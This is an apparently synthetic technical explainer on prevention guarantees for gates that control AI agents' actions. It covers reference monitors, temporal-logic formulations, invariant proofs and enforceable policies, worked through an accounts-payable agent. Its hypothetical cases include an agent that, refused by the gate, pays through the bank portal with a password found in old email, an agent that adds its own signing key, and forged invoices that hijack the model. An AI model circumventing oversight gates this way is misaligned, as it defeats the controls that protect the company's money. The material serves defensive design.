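# Prevention guarantees for gated AI actions: what it means for an effect to be unreachable without a valid authorisation

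## What a gate in front of an AI agent promises

An AI agent is an AI model together with the program that runs it and every process started on its behalf. Companies connect agents to email, databases and payment systems, which lets the agents change things outside themselves, for example by sending a message, deleting a table or moving money. A prevention guarantee is the claim that a particular change of this kind cannot happen unless somebody with the right to permit it has done so. A gate is the component that has to make this claim true, and it can refuse a requested action in time to prevent the change.

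For example, a company might run an agent in its accounts-payable department that reads invoices, compares them with orders and prepares payments. When an invoice for 900 euros arrives, the agent requests a transfer of that sum to the supplier named on it. The company's rules require a finance officer to sign for the transfer before any money is sent.

The model in this agent requests the transfer, and ordinary software carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the process. The developer lists the available operations, called tools. The model produces a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments, in this case the amount and the payee's account number. The software then reads the request, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model. A gate can therefore stand between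 the request and the operation. But Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and these operations have usually finished by the time the company's program receives the response. A gate inside that program would come too late for those tools.

The effect is the change outside the agent that someone wants to protect, here the debit of 900 euros from the company's account. Inside the gate, a checker tests whether the condition for letting the action through holds. Here it checks for the officer's signature over this payee and this amount. The signature records an authorisation, which is permission for a stated action under stated conditions from someone entitled to give it.

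Writers use these terms differently. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "grant" or "authorization" for the part of a user's authority that an agent receives for a task, and "approval" for a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. In those terms, the agent has a standing grant to prepare payments, and the officer's signature is an approval. For the gate, the signature is the required authorisation. Having a transfer tool on its list gives the agent no right to pay anyone, because the list shows only what the agent can invoke (Zhou and Zhang, 2026).

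### From proposal to effect

Between the agent's request and the debit lie several events that everyday speech runs together. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, separate five of them. Their paper is a preprint without peer review from the staff of a security vendor, Havenlon, but the distinctions do not rest on any measurement and a reader can judge them directly. In the example they look like this:

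1. The agent proposes the transfer by producing the tool call.
2. The finance officer reads the request and signs it.
3. The company's payment program turns the signed request into a command, an instruction on which the bank's systems could act.
4. The command reaches the gate, which stands in front of the bank connection. This is the attempt.
5. The bank debits the account, or it does not.

In a small system, one process may handle several of these steps. Wu and colleagues would still list them separately, because it matters which steps an intruder controls after breaking into that process.

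Even after the officer signs, the gate may refuse the payment because the approval has lapsed, the bank may reject the account number, or the connection may drop. Zhou and Zhang describe one case in which someone withdraws approval for an agent's message while it waits in a queue, and another in which a failed acknowledgement leaves delivery uncertain. In the second case, an agent that retries a payment may pay twice. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a rule language and a verified core for authorising agents' tool calls, takes a cautious approach. Once the monitor admits a call, the attempt uses up quota even if nobody learns the outcome, and the system rolls nothing back. Under such a rule, the agent could use up 900 euros of its limit on a payment that never went out.

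A debit also doesn't prove that anyone approved it. The money may leave by a path that avoids the gate, which Wu and colleagues call bypass, or pass through a gate that an attacker has compromised or an administrator has switched off or set up wrongly. They count the action as having occurred in all of these cases, and they treat a refusal as information about one path only. Suppose the gate refuses the agent's transfer at 10:00, and at 10:05 the agent logs into the bank's web portal with a password it found in an old email and pays the same invoice there. The gate's log shows a correct refusal, but the 900 euros have still left the account.

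The guarantee also depends on which event counts as the effect. In a bank transfer, the bank accepts the instruction, debits one account and credits another, and a transfer that ends in an error message may already have completed some of these steps. Wu and colleagues therefore advise treating each protected step separately, with its own point of no return. They also treat each individual payment as a separate action, so a second debit of 900 euros to the same supplier is a new effect and needs its own authorisation.

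### Training, monitoring and reversal

A gate is only one of several ways to deal with a wrongful payment, and the others do not support the same claim.

The company could choose a model trained to distrust odd invoices and instruct it never to pay without a signature. Both measures should make bad requests rarer. Suppose that one invoice in 10,000 still leads to a wrongful request. A company with 50,000 invoices a year should expect about five, and a fraudster who writes invoices to deceive the model could push that number higher. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares deployed agents with operating systems, identifies the underlying difficulty: one model receives the system's instructions, the user's request and the text of a file, and cannot tell them apart. The paper concludes that the enforcing component has to sit outside the model. With a working gate,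 the model still makes the five requests, but none of them moves money without a signature. Training is still useful because it leaves the officer fewer bad requests to deal with.

Monitoring detects an action after it has happened. For example, an alert at 10:06 might report that money left an account at 10:05. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for software-engineering agents, distinguishes prevention from monitoring by the order of events. It intercepts each system call (a program's request to the core of the operating system) and evaluates it before execution, so a denied operation never takes effect. This ensures that the decision comes before the operation, but not that the decision is correct. *AgentBouncer* uses a fixed profile to decide common requests and a second language model to decide the rest, so a harmful operation would still go through if that model wrongly approved it.

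People have long been tempted to settle for a reliable record of unauthorised actions instead of preventing them. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder compared such records to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the owner will notice the damage. They reported that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a break-in usually damages nothing physical and a clever attacker can erase the traces.

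Reversal comes later still. If the supplier sends the 900 euros back on Friday, the debit on Tuesday still happened, and in the meantime the company depended on the supplier's goodwill. Some systems prevent effects in a way that resembles reversal. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that applies an agent's file changes to a copy that only the agent can see. Discarding the copy prevents the effect, because nothing outside it has changed yet. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends the tool call, predicts the resulting state and either blocks the call or lets it run. A bank transfer reaches another party, so it can't be tried out on a private copy. *Kairos* can delay some such actions, but when the agent needs the real response to continue, the monitor must decide before the request leaves.

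Connecting an agent to tools through a common standard does not by itself give a company a gate. One such standard is the Model Context Protocol, whose *Tools* (2026) says there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, while "MUST" marks a requirement. The protocol does require servers to implement proper access controls, but it does not say that a payment needs a second person. A product could meet every requirement in the protocol and still pay the invoice before the finance officer has seen it.

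### The reference monitor

Much of the reasoning about gates goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried less about outsiders than about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs, because controls on who can enter the system don't stop such a user. An AI agent in accounts payable is in a similar position, but it can do harm without being malicious if it mistakes a forged invoice for a real one.

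The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks a list of authorised uses every time a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it.

- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the mechanism can switch off the protection. In the example, the agent must have no way to edit the gate's code or the list of officers who may sign.
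- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same requirements. A nightly batch run that pays invoices without consulting the gate would be such a program.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

Anderson applied these to a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always in force. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, including supporting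 software, which was far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it. Such break-in exercises can reveal flaws, but Anderson was sceptical about what they prove, because a failed attempt leaves the security of the system unknown. Likewise, a company that spends a month trying and failing to trick its payment agent still does not know whether the agent is secure.

By these three standards, Li and colleagues find, rules that a developer writes into a model's prompt meet none.

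Saltzer and Schroeder turned this thinking into design principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check of every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were wary of systems that save time by relying on an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. If a gate approves a payment only because it approved the same supplier last month, it has not checked the new payment.

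Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses an action unless it finds a reason to permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser and argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a gate releases payments only with a valid signature, and a programming error makes it reject valid signatures, the supplier complains within days and someone fixes the error. If the gate instead releases every payment except those that match a list of suspicious patterns, a gap in the list doesn't disrupt honest payments, so it may go unnoticed until a thief finds it.

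Requiring the officer's signature applies another of their principles, separation of privilege, which holds that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because no single deception or breach of trust can open it. Whoever forged the invoice has to deceive the officer as well as the agent.

### The trusted base

Anderson's monitor relied on correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. Every gate has similar dependencies. Its trusted base is the set of all parts whose failure could make the guarantee false. For the 900-euro transfer, this includes the gate's code and the computer it runs on, the keys that verify the officer's signature, the credentials for the bank connection, the people who can update any of these, and the officer. The agent should not be part of the trusted base, because the guarantee has to hold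 whatever the model produces.

Calling a part "trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* adds that a trusted system "must be trusted for something". The company trusts its officer to judge invoices, and it trusts the gate only to compare what she signed with what the agent asked for.

The list of things a guarantee depends on tends to be longer than it looks. *Agenra* has a verified core, but the application around it must supply correct descriptions of what each tool does, sound lookup rules and a proper procedure for issuing approvals. If someone has compromised the company's directory, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong address. Some of the listed components may also fail to be independent safeguards. Wu and colleagues group components by who controls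 them, because a second component adds nothing if whoever controls the first can rewrite its rules, forge its inputs, disable it or go around it. For example, an administrator who can install new signing keys can impersonate the finance officer. When Wu and colleagues analysed a protocol model of their own company's product, the ordinary route to the protected action needed the cooperation of five separately controlled domains, while a route through certificate replacement needed only three. The analysis did not establish whether anyone could bypass the deployed product.

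In the running example, the gate guarantees that in every possible run, the 900 euros leave the account only with a valid authorisation for that transfer. It does not guarantee that an approved transfer will go through. The guarantee depends on four conditions: the authorisation is valid when the debit happens, every path to the debit either passes through the gate or is closed, the checker accepts only what it should, and the records the checker relies on are accurate.

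## The guarantee written as a formal statement

Formally, the guarantee for the 900 euros is a statement about runs. A run, or trace, is one possible sequence of events in the system, such as the agent requesting the transfer, the finance officer signing it, and the bank debiting the account. Every run either respects the guarantee or breaks it, so one way to judge a formulation is to write down a few short runs, some of them fraudulent, and check which ones it allows.

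### A signature before every payment

Let e be the debit and a the officer's signature. The simplest formulation is

G(e → O a)

This is a formula of temporal logic, which deals with statements that can be true at one moment and false at another. G means "at every point in the run", the arrow means "if ... then", and O (for "once") means "now or at some earlier point". The whole formula means that at every point in the run, if the bank debits the account, the officer has signed by then.

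*Reelay* (2026), a framework for checking such formulas while a system runs, defines "once" this way, including the present moment. Other writers use operators that look forward. *Temporal Reasoning without Transitive Tables* (2007) expresses "p before q" as ¬((¬p) U q), where ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so p must not stay absent until q occurs. If the signature and the debit happen at the same instant, O accepts the payment and the "until" version rejects it. The difference doesn't matter in a model where events happen one at a time. But if a single step of the payment program both records an approval and sends the money, somebody has to decide whether that approval counts.

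The formula refers only to earlier events, so every violation occurs at a definite point, the first debit without a signature before it, and nothing that happens later can repair it. This makes the guarantee a safety property. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) cites the general result that safety properties correspond to formulas of this shape, a G followed by a formula without future operators. "Every signed payment eventually goes out" is a different kind of requirement, because no log can show a violation of it while the missing payment might still go out later.

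Once O a has become true, it stays true for the rest of the run. If the officer signs on Monday and withdraws her approval on Tuesday, a debit on Wednesday still satisfies the formula. The operator S, "since", deals with this. With w for the withdrawal, the requirement becomes

G(e → (¬w S a))

which means that the officer signed at some point and has not withdrawn her approval since. ("Once" is a special case of "since" with nothing to check in between, and *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) defines it like that.) An approval that lapses needs a clock as well. *Verification of Quantitative Temporal Properties in RealTime-DEVS* (2024) gives the example of a secure door that opens only if someone inserted an access card within the previous 20 seconds.

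### Matching the details and counting the signatures

The letters e and a leave out the details of the debit and the signature, and a thief can exploit that. Suppose the officer signs a payment of 900 euros to the supplier, and someone replaces the supplier's account number with a fraudster's before the payment goes out. G(e → O a) still holds, because a signature came before the debit.

The remedy is to give both events the same list of details. Let Sign(x) mean that the officer signs payment x, and Pay(x) that the bank makes payment x, where x contains the payee, the amount and anything else that matters. For every x, Sign(x) must now come before Pay(x).

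Researchers on security protocols, the message exchanges computers use to establish each other's identity, arrived at the same idea. In *A formal model for verifying security protocols*, Lam recalls that the best-known logic of the time required users to translate each message into formulas by hand, which could introduce mistakes. He and his student Thomas Woo instead modelled the parties as processes that exchange messages, and judged correctness over all execution sequences. One of the two kinds of requirement they found suitable was the correspondence assertion. As *A Spatial-Epistemic Logic for Reasoning about Security Protocols* (2011) explains, the modeller adds "begin" and "end" events to the protocol, and in every run a matching begin event must precede each end event. In the payment example, Sign is the begin event and Pay is the end event.

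Requiring the details to match prevents a changed payee but not a replay, in which someone uses a genuine message a second time. Cremers, Mauw and de Vink (2006) illustrate this in *Injective Synchronisation* with an electronic car key that sends an encrypted signal to unlock the car. A thief can't construct the signal, so whenever the car receives it, the key must have sent it at some point. But a thief who has recorded the signal can play it back and unlock the car whenever he likes. To rule this out, each unlocking must correspond to its own press of the key.

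Blanchet's *Automatic Verification of Correspondences for Security Protocols* (2008) defines both requirements exactly. Non-injective agreement means that if Pay(x) occurs in a run, Sign(x) occurs in it too. Injective agreement also requires an injective function φ that maps each step with a payment to a step with the matching signature, so that no two payments are mapped to the same signature. Blanchet traces both notions to Gavin Lowe, whose paper *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (1997) ranked authentication requirements by strength.

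The table applies the three formulations to short runs. Every payment is for 900 euros.

| Run | Order only: G(e → O a) | Matching details | One signature per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay(supplier) | broken | broken | broken |
| Sign(supplier), Pay(supplier) | holds | holds | holds |
| Sign(supplier), Pay(fraudster) | holds | broken | broken |
| Sign(supplier), Pay(supplier), Pay(supplier) | holds | holds | broken |

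In the last run, step 1 is the only signature, and steps 2 and 3 are payments. The function φ would have to assign step 1 to both payments, so it cannot be injective.

Blanchet's definition implies that a signature comes before its payment, although it doesn't mention order. If a signature came only after its payment, the same run cut off immediately after the payment would also be a possible run. It would contain a payment without a signature, which the requirement forbids. Since the requirement covers all runs, including the shortened ones, the signature must come first.

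The literature defines "one signature per payment" in more than one way, and the definitions can give different results. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), a collection of security properties for two protocol-checking tools, requires that a begin event came earlier and that no end event with the same data occurs at any other time. Suppose an officer's screen freezes, and she clicks twice and signs the same payment twice. If the bank then pays twice, this satisfies Blanchet's definition, because each payment has its own signature, but violates the one in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, because the two payments share the same data. The company probably wants the stricter version for invoices, but that version also rules out a legitimate second order for 900 euros unless x includes something unique, such as a payment number.

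Recent work on AI agents contains requirements of the same form. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) ties every new receipt for an effect to exactly one commit step, which fills a previously empty slot. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for safely reusing earlier approval decisions, uses up an approval's key at the first commit, so no later transaction can rely on it. The *ZeroGate* proof covers admission, the decision to let an action out, but not the outcome of the external call. *ZeroGate* warns that if a component checks one message and sends another, a match between the approval and the checked message has no bearing on the actual effect. The event Pay(x) should therefore describe what the bank did, including the account number it used. If it describes what the gate approved, a run with a changed payee could pass as an honest one.

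### Every run and every agent

Suppose the company checks last year's log and finds 50,000 payments, each with its own matching signature. The log records one run, and all three formulations hold for it. An auditor can report that no unauthorised payment happened, but whether one can happen depends on runs the log doesn't contain, such as a run in which the agent finds the old email with the password for the bank's web portal. Two companies could have identical logs even if only one of them had left such a password where its agent could find it.

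A prevention guarantee therefore covers all runs that the system could produce, with any agent that someone could connect to it. In full, it reads:

*For every agent, for every run of the system with that agent, and for every step at which the bank makes a payment x, there is an earlier step at which the officer signed x, and no other payment relies on that signature.*

Blanchet's definition has the same structure, with an adversary in place of the agent. The adversary can read every message on the public channels, compute with their contents, and send whatever it can construct. Blanchet argues that testing can't find security errors, because they appear only when a malicious party is present. A test team can play that party, but its failed attempts prove little, as with Anderson's break-in exercises.

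The words "for every agent" mean that the guarantee still holds when the agent changes in ways nobody can predict. The company might replace the model next month, or an attacker might use a forged invoice to take control of the current one. The guarantee already covers both the new agent and the hijacked one.

"Every agent" still needs limits, because an agent that starts out with the officer's signing key can authorise anything. In Blanchet's definition, the adversary starts with a stated list of public knowledge and can't produce the begin and end events itself. For the payment gate, only the officer's part of the model can therefore produce Sign(x). The analysis also treats the cryptography as perfect, so nobody can forge a signature without the key. *A Spatial-Epistemic Logic for Reasoning about Security Protocols* includes a faulty system in which the correspondence fails because the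 system leaks the parties' shared key to the attacker.

The modeller also has to place events correctly relative to messages. Blanchet records a begin event before the corresponding message goes out. If the model recorded Sign(x) only after the officer's signature had left her device, then in some run the signature would reach the gate and the bank would pay before Sign(x) was recorded, so the guarantee would fail even though nobody had done anything wrong.

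### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Programmers usually specify sufficient conditions, which guarantee a result when they are met. A typical specification for a transfer function is that the money moves if the caller supplies the right password. A prevention guarantee instead gives a necessary condition, without which the result cannot occur. A program can meet the first kind of specification and still allow theft. *Necessity Specifications for Robustness* (Mackay, Drossopoulou and colleagues, 2022) shows this with three versions of a small banking program.

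In all three versions, an account has a balance and a password, and a transfer moves 100 units to another account if the caller supplies the account's password. They differ in how the password can change:

- In the "good" module, a caller can set the password only while the account has none.
- The "bad" module adds a function that gives the account a new password and asks no questions.
- The "better" module has a function for changing the password too, but the caller must supply the old one.

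All three meet the ordinary specification of a transfer. But in the bad module, a thief can set the password to 42 and then use it to transfer the money. The theft is possible because the functions can be combined, even though each one meets its own specification.

Mackay and colleagues introduce three forms of statement to exclude the bad module. In each, A₁ describes a starting state, A₂ a later state, and A the necessary condition.

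- *from A₁ next A₂ onlyIf A*: if one step leads from A₁ to A₂, then A held at the start.
- *from A₁ to A₂ onlyIf A*: if any number of steps leads from A₁ to A₂, then A held at the start.
- *from A₁ to A₂ onlyThrough A*: if any number of steps leads from A₁ to A₂, then A held at some point along the way, with the two ends included.

The specification that works has the form *from ... to ... onlyIf*: the balance can be lower at any time in the future only if somebody outside the module has access to the account's password *now*. The good and the better module satisfy this. The bad one doesn't, because a thief who starts without the password can set a new one and take the money. A specification that covers only one step doesn't rule out the bad module. If it requires only that someone outside the module call the transfer function with the account's current password for the balance to fall, all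 three modules satisfy it, because the thief does use the current password after setting it himself.

The same condition with *onlyThrough* would again allow the bad module, because once the thief has set the password, someone outside has access to it before the money leaves.

This matters for the payment gate because G(e → O a) also requires only that something happened at some point in the run. If the agent can edit the gate's list of accepted signing keys, it can add its own key, sign the transfer with it and send the request. The formula still holds in every run of this gate if a means "someone made a signature with a key on the gate's list". One repair is to define a as an act of the finance officer, whatever the list contains. The other is to use an *onlyIf* statement about the present, which says that money can leave in future only if someone outside the gate can already use the officer's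 key.

*OnlyThrough* is similar to "once", except that it looks back only as far as the chosen starting state, not to the beginning of the run. Mackay and colleagues point out that ordinary temporal logic can't express this unless it has names for individual states, and that they needed such statements for their proofs.

Their example also shows that adding a feature can break a guarantee of this kind. A single extra function turned the good module into the bad one, with no change to the transfer code. Likewise, a company that gives its agent a new tool, or the gate a new settings page, can't assume that the old guarantee still holds.

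### Proof by invariant

Nobody can list all runs or all agents. Mackay and colleagues show that, in standard program logic, *from A₁ to A₂ onlyIf A₃* is equivalent to the claim that every possible piece of outside code, started in a state where A₁ holds and A₃ does not, ends in a state where A₂ does not hold. That is a separate claim for each program anyone could write. Reasoning about single steps avoids this problem because there are only a few kinds of step.

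An invariant is a fact that holds in every state the system can reach. Proving one means finding a candidate, checking that it holds in the initial state, and checking that no transition leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. If both checks succeed, the candidate holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on for runs of any length.

For a single payment of 900 euros, a model of the gate needs only two yes-or-no facts: whether the officer has signed and whether the bank has paid. This gives four states.

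| Signed? | Paid? | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | the initial state |
| yes | no | the officer has signed, and the payment is waiting |
| yes | yes | the bank has paid with a signature |
| no | yes | the bank has paid without a signature |

The candidate for the invariant is "if paid, then signed". It holds in every state except the last. The model has three kinds of transition:

- *Sign*: the officer signs, and "signed" becomes yes.
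- *Pay*: if "signed" is yes and "paid" is no, the gate releases the payment and "paid" becomes yes.
- *Other*: the agent does anything else it likes, and neither fact changes.

The initial state satisfies the invariant because the bank hasn't paid. *Sign* can't break it, since a signature never turns a signed payment into an unsigned one. *Pay* is possible only when "signed" is yes, so it leads to the state in which both facts are yes. *Other* changes neither fact. The invariant therefore holds in every reachable state, so the bank never pays without a signature in any run of this model. The proof covers every agent because *Other* stands for everything an agent might try. It assumes that an agent can change the two facts only through the gate.

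Now add the bank's web portal, for which the agent has found a password:

- *Portal*: the agent pays through the portal, and "paid" becomes yes.

This transition has no condition attached. When the officer has signed and the payment is waiting, it preserves the invariant. From the initial state, it leads directly to "not signed, paid", so the proof fails. The failed check also provides an example of the attack, a single-step run. Testers could easily miss it if they always had the officer sign before they tried the portal, but the proof has to cover *Portal* from every state that satisfies the invariant.

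Detecting a replay requires counts rather than the two yes-or-no facts, because "paid" is true after one payment and after two. Let s be the number of signatures for this exact payment and p the number of times the bank has made it. The invariant is p ≤ s. Both numbers start at zero, so the invariant holds. A signature adds one to s, which can't break it. If the gate pays only when p < s, then p is at most s afterwards, and the invariant still holds. But if the gate only checks that a signature exists, it will pay again when s = 1 and p = 1, which makes p = 2 and breaks the invariant.

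#### When the obvious invariant is too weak

The proof can fail even when the system is safe. Suppose that instead of examining the signature, the gate reads a field called "approved" in the payment database, which the officer's signing program fills in. The check of *Pay* then fails at the state "approved, not signed, not paid". The invariant "if paid, then signed" holds there, but the gate would pay and break it. The system may never be able to reach this state, but to use that fact in the proof, one has to add "if approved, then signed" to the invariant.

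The larger invariant takes more work to prove, because the proof must now cover every transition that can write to the "approved" field, including the script that imports old invoices and the screen where an administrator can correct entries. If one of these can set the field to yes without a signature, the proof fails again, this time because of a real weakness. Much of the value of such a proof comes from having to list everything that can change the data the gate relies on.

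Automatic tools also sometimes fail to verify safe systems. Blanchet's ProVerif can handle an unlimited number of protocol sessions because it does not track how many times each action occurs. This simplification can prevent it from proving a correct protocol, although it proved all the correct ones in Blanchet's experiments. If it proves a property, that property holds within the model.

#### From one step to many

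Mackay and colleagues use the same strategy to prove that their better module is safe. They first show that only the module's own functions can change the balance or the password, or reveal the password to anyone outside. Then they examine each function and show that neither reveals the password, that the balance falls only if someone calls the transfer function with the correct password, and that the password changes only if someone supplies the old one.

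They work backwards from these facts about single steps. If the balance is lower at the end of a run, some step lowered it, and the caller in that step knew the password. That password was either the original or a replacement set by someone who knew the previous one. Because the module never reveals a password, someone outside the module must have known the original at the start. The team used the proof assistant Coq to check the proof and the soundness of the underlying logic. The method doesn't yet cover modules that call unknown outside code.

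A rule that holds for each single step may not hold for a sequence of steps, and Mackay and colleagues include a faulty inference rule as a warning about this. In the payment example, the company might establish that the balance can't fall by 900 euros in one step without a signature. The agent could still lower the balance by 900 euros without a signature by making two payments of 450 euros, which need no signature under the company's rules. The inference from one step to many is valid if the condition concerns a change that has to happen at some single step, such as the change from "the balance is still 10,000 euros" to "the balance is no longer 10,000 euros".

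#### What the proof assumes

Sprenger's *Theory a0n_agree*, a machine-checked example close to the payment gate, models non-injective agreement in the proof assistant Isabelle. The model's state contains counts of two signals, "Running" for the begin event and "Commit" for the end event, and a set of corrupted data. The invariant is that if a Commit has occurred for some data, a Running has occurred for the same data, as long as the parties are honest and the data are not corrupted. Sprenger proves that the initial state satisfies this, because all counts are zero, and that every transition preserves it. The Commit transition requires only that the Running count is above zero and doesn't use up a Running, so one Running can support any number of Commits.

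The proof takes only a few lines because the condition on Commit is almost the invariant itself. Sprenger intends the model as a starting point for more detailed protocol models, where the difficulty lies in showing that real messages enforce the condition. A gate for AI agents raises the same difficulty. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) states that an agent executes an action only if the gate has accepted certificates, meaning pieces of checked evidence, for everything the action requires:

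□(exec(a) → ⋀ Accept)

Here □ is another symbol for G, a stands for the action, and ⋀ means that all the required acceptances hold. The accompanying text calls the result "intentionally modest", because it follows from the definition of the abstract gate and doesn't show that the deployed verifier is robust. Likewise, the four-state model above proves only that a gate with the stated transitions is safe. Somebody still has to show that the company's gate has only those transitions.

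For small models, a computer can do all the checking by visiting every reachable state, a method called model checking. Lam recalls suggesting this for security protocols when the computer scientist Ed Clarke visited his department in 1996, and Clarke's group had a working checker several months later. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes using it to check that, in every reachable state, no tool call can change the system without passing through a component that enforces the policy. A real agent has too many states to visit, so the check would use a simplified, finite model of its workflow.

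### Guarantees that hold because nothing happens

A gate with its network cable unplugged satisfies every formulation in this section. The bank never pays, so it never pays without a signature. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true, because an "if ... then" statement holds whenever its "if" part never comes true. The secure door from *RealTime-DEVS* would also meet the requirement never to open without a card if it never opened at all.

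Removing the transition *Pay* from the four-state model makes the proof shorter. A proof alone therefore doesn't show whether the company's gate is any use for paying suppliers. *ZeroGate* states this limit explicitly. Its main result is an implication in one direction, so the gate may refuse an action that the policy would have allowed.

A mistake in the specification can also make the guarantee vacuously true. Suppose the formula refers to an event called Pay, but after an update the bank connection reports its debits under the name Transfer. The monitor never receives a Pay event, so it reports that the guarantee holds even if money is leaving without signatures.

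A simple protection is to prove, alongside the guarantee, that there is at least one run in which the officer signs and the bank pays. In the four-state model, *Sign* followed by *Pay* is such a run. The gate alone can't ensure that every signed payment eventually goes through, because the bank may reject the account number. *AID-Guard* (2026), a protocol for actions that users delegate to agents, is meant to meet an intermediate requirement, that each reserved action results in either one effect or a certified finding that no effect occurred. Under such a requirement, the company can tell after a failed payment whether it is safe to try again.

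Mackay and colleagues discuss the objection that their specification is vacuous. The specification protects the balance as long as nobody outside the module has access to the password. But the account is useless unless its owner has the password, so this condition might never be met. They reply that the guarantee applies to limited stretches of a program. Suppose a program creates an account, keeps the password to itself and gives untrusted code only the account, so that the code can pay money in. While the untrusted code runs, nothing it can reach has the password, so it can't take money out.

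For the payment gate, the finance officer always has a signing key, so over a whole year the statement "money leaves only if someone can use the officer's key" excludes very little. It becomes useful for a night when the officer has locked the key away, no signed payments are waiting, and the agent is working through invoices alone. The guarantee then means that the balance in the morning is no lower than it was in the evening, whatever the agent read or tried overnight.

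## Which guarantees a gate can enforce, and which can be decided

A proof by invariant starts from a description of the whole system and covers every run at once. A working gate has only the events of the current run so far and the request that has just arrived, and it must answer before the next event. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers all mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would violate the policy, a class that includes reference monitors and firewalls. It shows that such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property.

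### Why a gate that can only stop a run is limited to safety properties

Schneider defines a policy as any yes-or-no condition on the set of runs a system can produce. He then derives three restrictions from how a monitor works.

- The monitor observes one run, so the policy must be a condition on each run separately. There has to be a test P̂ for single runs, and a system complies exactly when every one of its runs σ passes, that is, when P̂(σ) is true.
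- The monitor has no information about the future, and the run might end at any moment. If the beginning τ of a run fails the test, the monitor must stop the run there, even if a later event would have put things right. The policy therefore can't allow a repair: if P̂(τ) is false, P̂(τσ) must be false for every continuation σ.
- The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so every run that fails the test must have a finite beginning that already fails it.

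A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

The rule "no payment without an earlier signature" meets these requirements because it is a condition on single runs and nothing can repair an unsigned payment afterwards.

"Every signed payment is eventually made" breaks the second condition. Just after the officer signs, the invoice is still unpaid. If the gate treats this as a violation, it has to stop the run, which leaves the supplier unpaid. If it lets the run continue, the agent can postpone the payment indefinitely without ever committing a definite violation. Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce, a rule that forbids a seller who has accepted a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service. The seller can comply by doing nothing and keeping the money.

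Removing runs never breaks a safety property, so two gates in series enforce both of their rules. The company can therefore write the signature rule and a spending limit separately.

### A security automaton for the payment rule

Schneider describes enforceable policies with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a set of permitted transitions between them, and each event in the run moves it along a transition. If no transition fits the next event, the gate refuses that event. For a single payment x with its own payment number, three states are enough:

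```
             Sign(x)              Pay(x)
 unsigned ------------> signed ------------> paid
```

Every other event leaves the state unchanged, except that "unsigned" and "paid" have no transition for Pay(x). The gate therefore refuses the payment if the agent requests it before the officer has signed or replays the request after the payment. If the officer's screen freezes and she clicks twice, the second Sign(x) changes nothing, so the company pays once.

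In Schneider's model, the monitor terminates the program at the first attempted violation. Schneider notes that a monitor may instead report the refusal and let the program try another step, so a company need not shut down its payment agent over one unsigned request. Schneider adds that this option does not enlarge the set of policies monitors can enforce.

The automaton works only if the agent can't write to the automaton's state and the label Pay(x) covers every way of making the payment. Schneider warns that some ways to perform an operation may lie deep inside the system.

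### Spending limits need memory

Suppose the agent may make purchases without a signature, up to 500 euros each and 1,000 euros a month in total. It requests three payments of 400 euros in one month. Each is within the single-payment limit, but together they come to 1,200 euros, which exceeds the monthly limit.

A gate without memory decides using only the current request. If it accepts a payment of 400 euros once, it will accept the same request a third time, which exceeds a monthly limit of 1,000 euros. A lower limit per payment doesn't solve this, because the agent can still exceed the monthly limit with 1,001 payments of one euro. The agent can repeat any request the gate has accepted, so a memoryless gate can enforce the monthly limit only by refusing every payment.

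The gate can fix this by storing one number, the total so far, t. It accepts a payment of n euros only if t + n ≤ 1,000, and then adds n to t. After two payments t is 800, and the gate refuses the third because 800 + 400 is more than 1,000. This is a security automaton with one state for each possible total, which makes 100,001 states if the gate counts in cents. The storage is bounded because the total can never pass the limit, though Schneider points out that some other safety properties involving running sums need storage that grows without bound.

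The stored total has to cover everything the limit covers. If one gate handles bank transfers and another handles card payments, and each keeps its own total, the agent can spend 1,000 euros through each. Schneider recommends giving each component its own automaton when all the events the automaton needs occur at that component. For a budget across two channels, the gates must either share one total or divide the budget, for example 600 euros for transfers and 400 for cards. If a restart sets t back to zero, the agent can likewise spend up to the full limit again.

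### Gates that can hold back and insert actions

Many real monitors do more than refuse actions. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study edit automata, which can also suppress an action the program requested and insert one it didn't.

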